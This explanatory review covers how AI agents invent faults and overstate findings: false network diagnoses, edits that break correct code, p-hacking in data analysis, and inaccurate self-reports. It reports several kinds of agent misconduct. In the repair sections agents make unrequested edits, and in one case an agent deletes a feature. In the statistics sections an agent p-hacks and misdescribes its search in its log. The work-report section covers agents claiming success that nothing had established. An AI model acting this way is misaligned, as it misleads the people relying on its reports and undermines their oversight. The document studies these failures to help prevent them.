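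Most diagnosis benchmarks don't discourage this, because every case contains a fault. An agent that always names a fault loses no points, and its developers can't tell from the score that it would do the same on a healthy system. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses a better design to test systems that check other agents' work. Each of its 637 pairs contains a clean version of a run and a version with a deliberately introduced fault. The score is the share of faulty versions flagged minus the share of clean versions flagged, so a checker that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

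### Tickets about healthy networks

Tseng and colleagues measured over-diagnosis with 72 tickets that report a fault on a healthy network. Three agents each attempted every ticket three times, with up to 20 turns per attempt. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had 22 diagnostic tools. SADE, a research agent, ran on the same model and had the same tools plus playbooks for different families of network fault. ReAct ran on GPT-5 and used the tools in a simple loop.

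| Agent | Runs that reported a fault | Runs that reported none | Runs without an answer | False faults as a share of answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | 51 | 159 | 6 | 24% | 0.933 |
| ReAct | 33 | 176 | 7 | 16% | 0.845 |
| Claude Code | 21 | 177 | 18 | 11% | 0.892 |

SADE did worst even though it had the most diagnostic knowledge. It uses the same model and tools as Claude Code, so its playbooks are the most likely reason. Each playbook adds places to look, and a longer search of a healthy network will turn up more conditions that look odd. Tseng and colleagues credit the playbooks with helping SADE locate real faults, but their results show no such benefit on 80 accurate tickets about real faults, where SADE averaged 0.912 out of 1, Claude Code 0.942 and ReAct 0.941.

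SADE's false diagnoses also came with good evidence. The reasoning score averages three ratings by a language model: whether the agent's observations support its claims, whether its inferences follow, and whether it separated the cause from plausible alternatives. SADE scored highest on these healthy networks, at 0.933. That average includes its 159 correct runs, so it doesn't directly show how the 51 false ones scored. But even if every correct run had scored 1, the false ones would still need to average about 0.72.

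This kind of evidence shows that a condition exists, but not that it is a fault. An agent can quote a firewall rule accurately without knowing whether the network's owners intended it. To report the condition as a fault, the agent would also need to show that it causes the symptom in the ticket. In many of these runs, the agent had already established that the symptom wasn't occurring, so the condition couldn't be causing it.

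In practice, an agent can't always disprove a complaint so conclusively. A short test with no lost packets, for example, doesn't rule out a gateway that fails at random. The benchmark's network was known to be healthy because it was built that way. An agent on a real network could honestly report only that it hadn't reproduced the problem, and list what it had checked.

The ticket's wording made a large difference. Tseng and colleagues rewrote each of the 72 tickets in five ways without changing the networks, and ran each version twice.

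| Ticket | False faults as a share of answers, all agents | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 17% | 11% |
| Non-technical, confidently blames a component | 16% | 7% |
| Non-technical, apologetic, names no cause | 31% | 20% |
| The same, in a demanding tone | 28% | 19% |
| Non-technical, suspects a cause but is unsure | 35% | 51% |
| The same, without addresses or device names | 47% | 74% |

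Confidently worded tickets caused the fewest false diagnoses, although an agent might be expected to defer to a confident user. A vague complaint gives the agent no definite claim to test and reject, so it searches more widely. On the vaguest tickets, Claude Code also failed to answer in 49% of its runs. Asking the user which machine is affected, and when, could therefore prevent more false findings than asking the agent to be careful.

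None of this happened when there was a real fault. The agents averaged 0.957 on tickets that named the wrong device and 0.911 on tickets that named the wrong cause, because there was a stopped service or missing route to find regardless of the ticket. The researchers wrote the tickets, and real users may complain differently. The study also covers only three agents, whose models are no longer the newest, so its percentages are a poor guide to other agents.

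### Watching a healthy application

*DEVOPS-GYM* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes healthy applications in its set of just over 30 monitoring tasks. The agent can't read the application's code. It has command-line tools such as `top`, which lists running processes and their processor and memory use, and it must name the type of anomaly or report that there is none. The researchers found that agents often mistook ordinary variation for an anomaly, but they don't give a separate false-alarm rate. The best combination of agent and model, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), completed 20.56% of the monitoring tasks.

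Some agents correctly reported no anomaly in a healthy application, but only by luck. They had run a command once and noticed nothing unusual. A single reading would also have looked normal if the application had a memory leak, which becomes visible only as memory use rises over several minutes.

### Repairing programs that already work

An agent that can edit code may act on a false finding before anyone reads it. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured the consequences by having a model look for bugs in a program, apply its own fix, and then examine the result again. They used two probabilities:

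repair rate = probability that the next version is correct, if the current one is incorrect

damage rate = probability that the next version is incorrect, if the current one is correct

The programs were C++ submissions to 20 programming-contest problems, with 40 submissions per problem, and were typically about 40 lines long. A version counted as correct if it passed the contest's hidden tests. The models either replaced one passage at a time or rewrote the whole program. The table shows the results when the model always chose its most likely output.

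| Model | Type of edit | Damage rate in runs that began with a correct program | Repair rate in runs that began with an incorrect program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One passage | 29.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole program | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One passage | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Whole program | 9.9% | 1.9% |

The rates are averages over all the rounds in a run. At the rates in the second row, one round over 90 correct and 10 incorrect programs would break about 15 programs and repair one. With some randomness allowed in the output, the rates for whole-program rewrites were much lower, at about 1.5% for damage and below 0.5% for repair.

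Repeating the process doesn't necessarily correct the damage. If the repair and damage rates stayed constant, the share of correct programs would eventually settle at the repair rate divided by the sum of the two, whatever the starting share. When Gemini changed one passage at a time in initially correct programs, its repair rate was 6.2% and its damage rate 29.3%, so about 17% of the programs would eventually be correct. This is only a rough estimate, because real rates vary from round to round and some runs stop early.

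Some runs never converged on a final program. In one, Gemini changed a length calculation from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round, each time describing the existing line as a bug. In its first explanation, it gave reasons for using `l - k + 1`, the expression it was about to remove. The model received only the current version of the program, so it had no record of its earlier change. Some of these cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the final code was correct depended on when the loop stopped.

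Wang-Lin and colleagues also studied the Qwen model's internal representations. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over programs that the model confidently called buggy and over programs it confidently called bug-free, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference defines a direction, and the researchers could shift the model's internal numbers in that direction while it worked.

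Pushing the model away from "buggy" made it stop editing, so it left the correct programs intact but fixed none of the incorrect ones. With a similar push, it judged a program that printed "Hello, Word!" to be correct. Pushing it towards "buggy" made it report more problems, and it often proposed replacing lines that the program didn't contain. It wrote that a working program that printed "Hello, World!" was correct and also contained a bug.

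The researchers interpret the direction as the model's internal representation of buggy code, but they derived it from the model's judgments and didn't check those judgments against actual bugs. The experiment demonstrates control over how readily the model edits. It doesn't show that this method can make the model better at distinguishing correct code from incorrect code.

Both models are small and old, the programs were short, and the models had no tests and no record of earlier edits. A working agent usually has tests and a record of its edits. A later section covers the rule that an agent must produce a failing test before it repairs anything.

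### Bug reports that someone has already resolved

Larger agents also make unnecessary edits, even when they have tests and the project's history. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports from open-source Python projects after applying the developers' own fix, which was in the latest commit. The agents should have left the program alone, but they changed it in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and the agent software. These figures exclude changes to tests and documentation.

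Not all of these edits followed from a false finding. In many runs the agent never checked whether the bug still occurred, and its edit implied that it did. In others it recognised that the bug was gone but edited the code anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that models learn to make such edits in training, where most tasks require a change. They didn't test that explanation, but the effect of their instructions is consistent with it.

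| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then resolve it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or abstain if there is nothing to fix | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had no significant effect. Telling the agent to reproduce the bug helped only when the instruction also made it acceptable to do nothing. This combined instruction didn't make the agents worse at repairing bugs that no earlier patch had touched. It did cause trouble when an earlier patch had only partly fixed the bug, because an agent allowed to do nothing will sometimes do so when the problem looks solved at a glance. On 150 such tasks, the share that GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left alone rose from 77.3% to 93.6%.

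Newer models still try to fix correct code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that contained nothing to fix, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 80% and deleted the new feature in the remaining 20%. When an external checker also reported no violations, the agents had a reason to stop, and they left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five pull requests are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference with the checker is large.

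### Reviewers that reject correct code

A reviewer can make the same error just by reading the program. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. Half the programs were supposed to be correct and half had a known bug. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix.

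More elaborate prompts usually led to more rejections of correct code. On one of the three sets of programs, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 58.5% when also asked for an explanation, and 73.2% when asked for a fix as well. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.2%, 34.1% and 36.0%. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so GPT-4o rejected the code before writing any explanation or fix. The request for a justification seems to have been enough to make rejection more likely. GPT-4o also stopped accepting the few buggy programs it had previously let through.

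Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting supposedly correct code. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another 14.1%, the model relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Models rarely complained about style or speed.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and found these rejection rates far too high. Scored in the original way, his reviewers rejected 20.3% of supposedly correct programs under the most elaborate prompt, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results. Many of the remaining rejections came from faulty labels, so some of the reviewers' "false" findings were right. The released code for one set of programs defined its tests but never ran them. That set's 533 pairs of programs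 covered only 91 tasks, so a single wrong label could count against a reviewer several times. Farrag also found defects in 79 programs that had passed a first audit.

With corrected labels, the reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. Jin and Chen's main result therefore still holds, but much more weakly. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag's last search for hidden defects covered only programs that a reviewer had rejected. That search could show that a rejection was right, but it couldn't find defective programs that every reviewer had accepted.

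When a reviewer given the elaborate prompt correctly rejected a buggy program, its proposed fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. A developer may well accept the prompt's two extra false alarms in every 90 correct programs in exchange for working fixes.

### When models miss more faults than they invent

In some tests, models miss real bugs more often than they report false ones. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 500 questions about C programs. Each question concerned one property, such as whether the program always finishes or ever uses memory outside its allotted area. Half the programs violated the property. In one run, the models missed 1,069 violations and raised 148 false alarms, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 detected the largest share of violations, 92.0%, and correctly cleared 98.3% of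 the programs that had none.

In 27% of the misses, the model found the violation but then decided it was harmless, which is the opposite of over-diagnosis. In one case, it noted that a program wrote 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure but judged this acceptable because it wouldn't cause a crash.

The form of the question probably explains part of the difference. Each prompt defined the property and told the model to answer "OKAY" if it held, even if the program had other problems. So, unlike SADE, the model couldn't report an unrelated oddity as a finding. Bayer and colleagues didn't compare this with an open-ended request to find bugs, so the explanation is untested. Still, it suggests that someone checking for a particular fault could ask the agent about that fault.

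The ratio of 7.2 to 1 also depends on half the programs containing a violation. The counts imply that the models missed about 31% of violations and raised a false alarm on about 4% of sound programs. At those rates, if only 50 programs in 1,000 contained a violation, the same models would raise about 40 false alarms and miss only about 15 violations.

### What share of reported faults are real

The share of reported faults that are real is the *positive predictive value* (PPV). It depends on the agent and on how common faults are in the systems it examines:

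PPV = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here *p* is the share of systems that have a fault, *s* is the share of faulty systems on which the agent reports the fault, and *f* is the share of healthy systems on which it reports one. The numerator represents true reports and the denominator all reports.

Suppose an agent examines 1,000 systems, 5% of which are faulty, and detects 93% of the faults. It reports 46.5 real faults on average. If its false-alarm rate is 11%, like Claude Code's on the standard tickets, it also reports faults on 104.5 of the 950 healthy systems, so only 31% of its reports are real. At SADE's rate of 24%, it makes 228 false reports, and the share of real ones falls to 17%.

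| Share of systems with a fault | PPV if f = 1% | PPV if f = 11% | PPV if f = 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 31% | 17% |
| 20% | 96% | 68% | 49% |
| 50% | 99% | 89% | 79% |

These illustrations use assumed values. The 93% detection rate is close to the agents' average score on real faults in the network study, but that score also reflected the quality of the explanation. The false-alarm rates come from agents responding to tickets reporting a fault, and the rates might differ for routine inspections.

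The table shows why an agent can earn a good reputation in one job and fail in another. If it investigates users' complaints and half of them are justified, an agent with a false-alarm rate of 11% will be right about nine times in ten when it reports a fault. If a team then has it inspect every system each night, most of its reports will be false. Even catching every fault would raise the share of correct reports only from 31% to 32%, because nearly all the error comes from the healthy systems.

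If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, the formula with Farrag's corrected rates gives a PPV of 75% for reviewers that return only a verdict and 65% for those that also explain and fix. About a third of the rejections from the second group would be mistaken, even though its false-alarm rate is only 5.9%.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the PPV (the share of reports that were confirmed) below 5%. Each false report took up a maintainer's time. The figure combines many tools and people hoping for a payment, so it doesn't measure any one agent's accuracy.

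A second agent's opinion should help if its errors are independent of the first agent's. If two agents each have a false-alarm rate of 11% and a detection rate of 93%, and a team accepts only the faults that both report, the formula uses the square of each rate. With 5% of systems faulty, the PPV rises from 31% to 79%. But agents that share a model or see the same misleading evidence don't err independently, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. *Refute-or-Promote* describes more than 80 agents, some instructed to challenge the finding, that unanimously agreed the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw. A single test on the software showed that the flaw did not exist.

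## How repeated analysis of one dataset produces chance findings

An agent that rarely raises a false alarm on a single check will still raise one if it makes enough checks. This is why nightly inspection of many healthy systems produces mostly false reports, and the same thing can happen within one dataset. In any dataset, some customer groups or hours of the day look worse than others by chance. An agent that examines enough of them will find one that resembles a fault, even if every join and filter in its queries is correct.

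Statisticians describe this risk with *p-values*. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. Analysts usually call a result *statistically significant* if its p-value is below a threshold, α, of 0.05. A test on data with no effect therefore gives a significant result, a false positive, 5% of the time. For m independent tests:

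chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − α)^m

Each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive, so the chance that 20 tests all avoid one is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance of at least one false positive. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) notes that this chance exceeds 99% for 100 tests.

### Tests that nobody counts

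Suppose a shop asks an agent whether checkouts fail unusually often anywhere. The table covers five types of customer, four regions and 24 hours of the day, and the failures are random. Comparing each customer type, region and hour with the rest takes 33 tests, which at the 5% significance level gives roughly an 82% chance of at least one false positive. Combining the three columns gives 5 × 4 × 24 = 480 groups, and about 24 of them will look significant.

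This can happen even if the agent runs only one test, because a single query can return the failure rates of all 480 groups. If the agent sees that the rate is highest for wholesale customers in the north at 3 a.m., it may test only that group and get a p-value of 0.002. About one of the 480 groups will have a p-value that low by chance, so the result is weaker than it looks. The agent's record contains only one test, and its report probably won't mention the other 479 groups.

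Choosing an analysis after seeing the data therefore has the same effect as running many tests. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, warns that such choices make the effective number of tests much larger than the number reported. Even a mild preference for lower p-values can produce more chance findings. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent with two possible analyses. It reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports the second. When it reports the first analysis on data with no effect, the result is significant 9.75% of the time instead of 5%, the same rate as running two independent tests and reporting the one with the lower p-value.

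The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 480 groups, a p-value would have to be below about 0.0001. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported discoveries. Both methods require counting every test that was run.

The number of tests an agent will run overnight isn't known in advance, so Sargsyan's system gives the agent an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, each discovery restores some of it, and the software won't run a test without updating the budget. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of discoveries were false with a fixed threshold and about 1% with the budget. The budget covers only formal tests, so it wouldn't account for an agent scanning 480 failure rates before testing one. The system therefore runs each test on data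 reserved for testing.

### Significant results from data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues measured how often agents report chance results. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and debt, at two dates, and the programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the statistical model.

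GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of the 99 usable datasets, compared with 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the 18 outcome measures were independent, testing each one once would give at least one significant result about 60% of the time, so GPT-6-Luna must have searched more widely. It also reported a significant result in 99 of 102 datasets from three published economics experiments in which the researchers had made sure that the treatment had no effect.

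The request pressured the agents to find something, so these rates may not apply to neutral questions. But many ordinary requests create similar pressure, such as when a developer asks what is wrong with a service.

A reviewer would have had trouble spotting the problem from the code. When the researchers ran the agents' programs on new data with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about the rate expected by chance. The analyses were sound, but the agents had chosen them because they gave striking results on one dataset.

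Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests, but this didn't work because they had decided which tests to count after seeing the data. In a separate analysis of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". It wrote in its log that the search was a "breadth check" and that the results had not influenced its decisions.

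Gunsilius and colleagues correct for the search by repeating it. They run the agent's chosen analysis on random subsamples of the data and sort these by whether the p-value is at least as small as the original. They then give subsamples of both kinds to fresh copies of the agent, with the original request, and record how often each copy chooses the same analysis. From this they calculate a multiplier:

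λ = probability of choosing the analysis when its p-value is this small ÷ overall probability of choosing it

The corrected p-value is the original multiplied by λ. In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of the favourable subsamples and about 0.3% of the others. The median λ was 19, and the correction reduced the share of significant results from 98% to 5.1%. In the immigration analysis, the result remained significant after a λ of 2.42 raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

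The correction took up to 640 extra agent runs per analysis in the simulated trials and 1,000 in the immigration analysis, and it misses some real effects. In simulated trials with a real effect, the correction detected it 49.5% of the time using 240 extra runs, while a test chosen in advance would have detected it 78.8% of the time. The correction also relies on the agents to describe their own analyses accurately.

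### Running the same question on shuffled data

A simpler approach is a *negative control*, in which the agent runs the same analysis on data known to contain no effect. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) took 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, and shuffled every column independently. Each column kept its values, but the values in a row no longer belonged together, so any remaining relationship was due to chance.

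The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered on a scale from 0 for a strong "no" to 100 for a strong "yes". The researchers also made five changes that shouldn't affect a careful analyst's answer. They added irrelevant columns, replaced column names with generic ones, swapped names between columns, or began the question by stating a strong belief that the answer was "yes" or that it was "no". For each dataset, the agent ran 20 times per change on both the real and the shuffled data, for a total of 100 runs on each. The type of change accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in scores.

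Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks. The *Yes check* asks whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. They drew 10,000 random resamples of the 100 scores, and a dataset passed if fewer than 5% of the resamples averaged 50 or less. The *Overlap check* compares the distributions of scores on real and shuffled data:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f is the density of scores at each point x on the scale. An overlap of 0 means the distributions are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. A dataset passed if its overlap was below 0.2, a threshold the researchers chose.

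| Question | Average score, shuffled data | Average score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a teacher's beauty affect student ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | Both |
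| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location decide contests between capuchin monkeys? | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | Neither |
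| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on others vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only one. The agent answered "yes" at least once for every dataset, so a user who ran it only once could have received a positive answer to any of the 11 questions. For the five datasets that failed both checks, the agent usually answered "no", and the risk was that a single run would happen to produce a "yes".

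The mortgage and school questions had similar average scores, but the agent's answers about schools varied more and overlapped more with its answers on noise. Neither classification was stable. The mortgage question took about 100 runs to settle, while eight of the 11 datasets needed ten or fewer.

An agent that mistakes a coincidental correlation for a cause could still pass both checks, because shuffling removes misleading relationships along with real ones. The agent could also give too much weight to tiny effects. When the researchers replaced the shuffled data with data in which the explanatory variables accounted for 1% of the variation in the outcome, the agent's average answer to the football and mortgage questions was "yes".

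### Why the agent answered "yes" to noise

Rewolinski and colleagues found two reasons for most of the "yes" answers on shuffled data. One was that the agent misunderstood statistical significance. In one run, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had affairs, and the p-values were 0.78 and 0.87. The agent still reported evidence that having children makes affairs less likely, and gave a score of 80. This is a misread observation, because the agent calculated p-values that gave no evidence of an effect and then treated them as evidence for one.

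In other runs, the agent tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one. In the chimpanzee data, age and help had no significant effect, but sex had a p-value of 0.012, so the agent answered with a "weak yes". Three independent tests on noise have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result. The question's wording contributed to this error, because it asked about age, sex and help together, which allows a "yes" if any one of them appears to matter.

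Confidence estimates did little to identify the unreliable answers. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a higher score. Its estimates correlated with the actual share of higher scores at 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on noise (1 would mean a perfect ranking). Most estimates fell between 30 and 70 regardless of the analysis.

Human analysts also disagree about the same data. The football question came from an earlier project in which 29 teams of researchers each analysed the dataset. Three data scientists scored the teams' reports on the agent's scale, and 76% counted as "yes", compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human scores were more evenly spread, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40. But the human teams never analysed shuffled data, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would find effects in noise less often than the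 agent.

Most of the study used this one agent, which is no longer new, and the model may have seen the published datasets in training. But the method will work with any agent, and a few runs on shuffled data are an easy way to test a surprising result before anyone acts on it.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

An agent's search can also favour a particular answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It read a short statement of its belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, then fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 as its result. Twenty agents worked from each belief.

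On the immigration question, agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to find that immigration reduces support for welfare, and those with pro-immigration beliefs tended to find the opposite. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures, so the agents could produce opposing results from noise.

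Both groups of agents got nearly the same results in the first round, but the gap between them grew over the ten rounds and widened again when the agents chose which result to report. In one example from the logs, two agents with different beliefs found a similar negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent accepted it, while the pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and tried a model that adjusted for them.

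Reviewing the final analyses did little to expose this, because a reviewer who sees one reasonable analysis can't know what the others showed. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses, and a majority of human reviewers approved 31 of a sample of 40.

Miao and colleagues therefore propose comparing a reported result with those of other reasonable analyses of the same data. Their *m-value* measures how extreme it is among them. For a reported result t:

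m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results ≤ t) and (share with results ≥ t)

An m-value describes how a result varies across different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value describes how it might vary if the same analysis were run on new data. A procedure called *Agentic Bootstrap* estimates the m-value by having agents with opposing and neutral beliefs try many analyses. It logs every analysis and discards those that fail review. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. Of the results that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their results at random from these analyses.

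Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on which beliefs the agents receive. Adding agents with extreme views can make an extreme result look ordinary, even though the data and the analysis stay the same. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same results, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

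Newer agents may therefore resist an assigned belief, but GPT-6-Luna also reported significant effects in 97 of 99 datasets that contained no real effect. A request for a compelling result influenced it far more than a political opinion did. The m-value can miss selection for strong results. GPT-6-Luna's chosen immigration result had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, because about 12% of the analyses tried by agents with various beliefs were at least as negative. The replay method still detected that the agent had favoured the analysis for the strength of its result.

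Sometimes only the written conclusion changes. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told agents to look for the defensible result that best supported a hypothesis. The estimates barely moved, but Claude Code changed its verdict on the hypothesis, while Codex did not. A reader could catch this error by comparing the verdict with the estimates, without rerunning the analysis.

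### Unfavourable days in A/B tests

Similar problems occur in commercial use. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse such tests. In some sessions, the agent recommended *p-hacking*, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant, for example by removing readings from unfavourable days.

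Users sometimes asked for repeated analysis directly. One asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. A four-week test contains 22 such periods, and each is another chance of a false positive. An analyst would once have needed hours to check them all, but the agent can do it in seconds.

Meta's agent chooses which procedures to run, and conventional code calculates every number in its reports. This protects against invented figures and arithmetic errors, but not against a decision to exclude a particular day's data.

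Daley and colleagues now audit completed sessions for searches across metrics or dates, exclusions added after the results were in, and tests extended after someone saw the results. They let staff look anywhere when debugging, but a decision to launch a product should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration the team chose before the test began. They don't report how common p-hacking was or how much the audits have reduced it.

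Writing down an analysis in advance, called preregistration, works only if the analyst hasn't already tried it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher using a language model can run and revise an analysis immediately and repeatedly, so traditional preregistration offers little protection. An agent with access to a company's database can do the same with last month's records. Testing on new data is a better safeguard. If the agent notices that checkouts by wholesale customers in the north fail at 3 a.m., it can test that one claim on the following week's checkouts.

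### Errors in a single test

An agent can choose the wrong statistical test even with one hypothesis and no search. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks based on data from economics, biology and medicine. Each task states a hypothesis, and the agent must choose a test, calculate a p-value and decide whether the result is significant at 0.05.

On P-Bench, GPT-5.4 reached the right decision in 92.9% of attempts at the easy tasks but only 58.3% at the hard ones, which involve more demanding methods or deliberately flawed data. With only two possible decisions, 58.3% isn't far above guessing. When the p-value also had to be close to the reference answer, the scores fell to 64.7% and 30.5%. Some of those mismatches may come from using a different but defensible method, and the scores count false discoveries and missed effects together. P-Bench doesn't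 test whether agents correct for multiple comparisons.

In one task, the agent had to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour was related to the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme values distorted the data. GPT-5.4 detected them but used linear regression anyway, and reported a highly significant relationship. The relationship was not significant in a test that compares only the rank order of the values, which gives extreme values much less influence.

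## How tentative findings become firm reports, and what they cost

Agents also disregard warning signs in everyday development work, just as GPT-5.4 disregarded the extreme values in the tumour data. An agent's records may contain a good reason to doubt a claim that the agent presents as settled in its *work report*, its account of what it did and found.

### How a guess becomes a fact

In the study by Yang and colleagues, a tentative finding about the application that played no sound became firm in a single handoff. A subagent, which works on one piece of a task and returns a summary, suggested that one audio component might not be receiving data. The main agent dropped the word "might" and changed the diagnosis, reporting a defect in the component itself rather than a possible problem with what reached it. The main agent then wrote a replacement that compiled, which showed only that the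 new code was valid. A main agent often sees a subagent's conclusion without the output behind it, so once the hedge is gone, nothing in its prompt indicates how weak the evidence was. Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake when it relied on a helper agent's guess to tell a researcher that a dataset's documentation was wrong.

An agent can also filter out reasons for doubt before it reads them. In another case, an agent ran Biome, a linter (a program that checks source code for mistakes and untidy formatting), but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". One line was left: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but the line meant that Biome had run and changed nothing. A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line when it has found problems. The agent's filter had removed the lines that would have listed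 them.

That was a false claim of success, but an agent can falsely report a fault in the same way. For example, it might search a log for warnings and miss the successful retries.

Leaving a hedge in the report doesn't always help. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent wrote that the plugin "should start normally" and assured the user that it wouldn't hang, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues recommend stating what the test covered and what remains unchecked, which is more useful than writing "should". In the checkout example, the agent could have written that the service logged 40 resets and 40 successful retries, and that it hadn't checked whether any order was lost.

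### What the unfaithful claims were about

Yang and colleagues call a false or unsupported claim about an agent's own work *unfaithful*. To find examples, they started with 1,221 passages labelled as inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions. They could classify 339 of the claims that agents had retracted when challenged, and some of these fit more than one category.

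| Category | What the agent did | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | Said that work was complete or working when it was not, or when nothing had established it | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | Gave a wrong number, action or check result | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | Stated an unproven cause or a wrong rule about how something behaves | 42 | 12.4% |
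| Misattributed evidence | Credited real work or results to the wrong source, component or version | 28 | 8.3% |

Overstated success is much more common here than false problems. The closest match to an ungrounded diagnosis is a subtype of faulty explanation in which the agent presents a possible cause as an established one. This subtype accounts for 25 claims, and claims of overstated success outnumber them by more than nine to one. Even if every claim in the other three categories were a false finding, which is far from the case, overstated success would still be twice as common.

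Some of the other claims describe problems that didn't exist. One agent had to explain why a tool called Fractor hadn't printed its closing message. It reported that Fractor doesn't print the message during a dry run, a trial that changes no files. The user then showed it output from a dry run that included the message, so the agent's explanation was wrong and the missing message was still unexplained.

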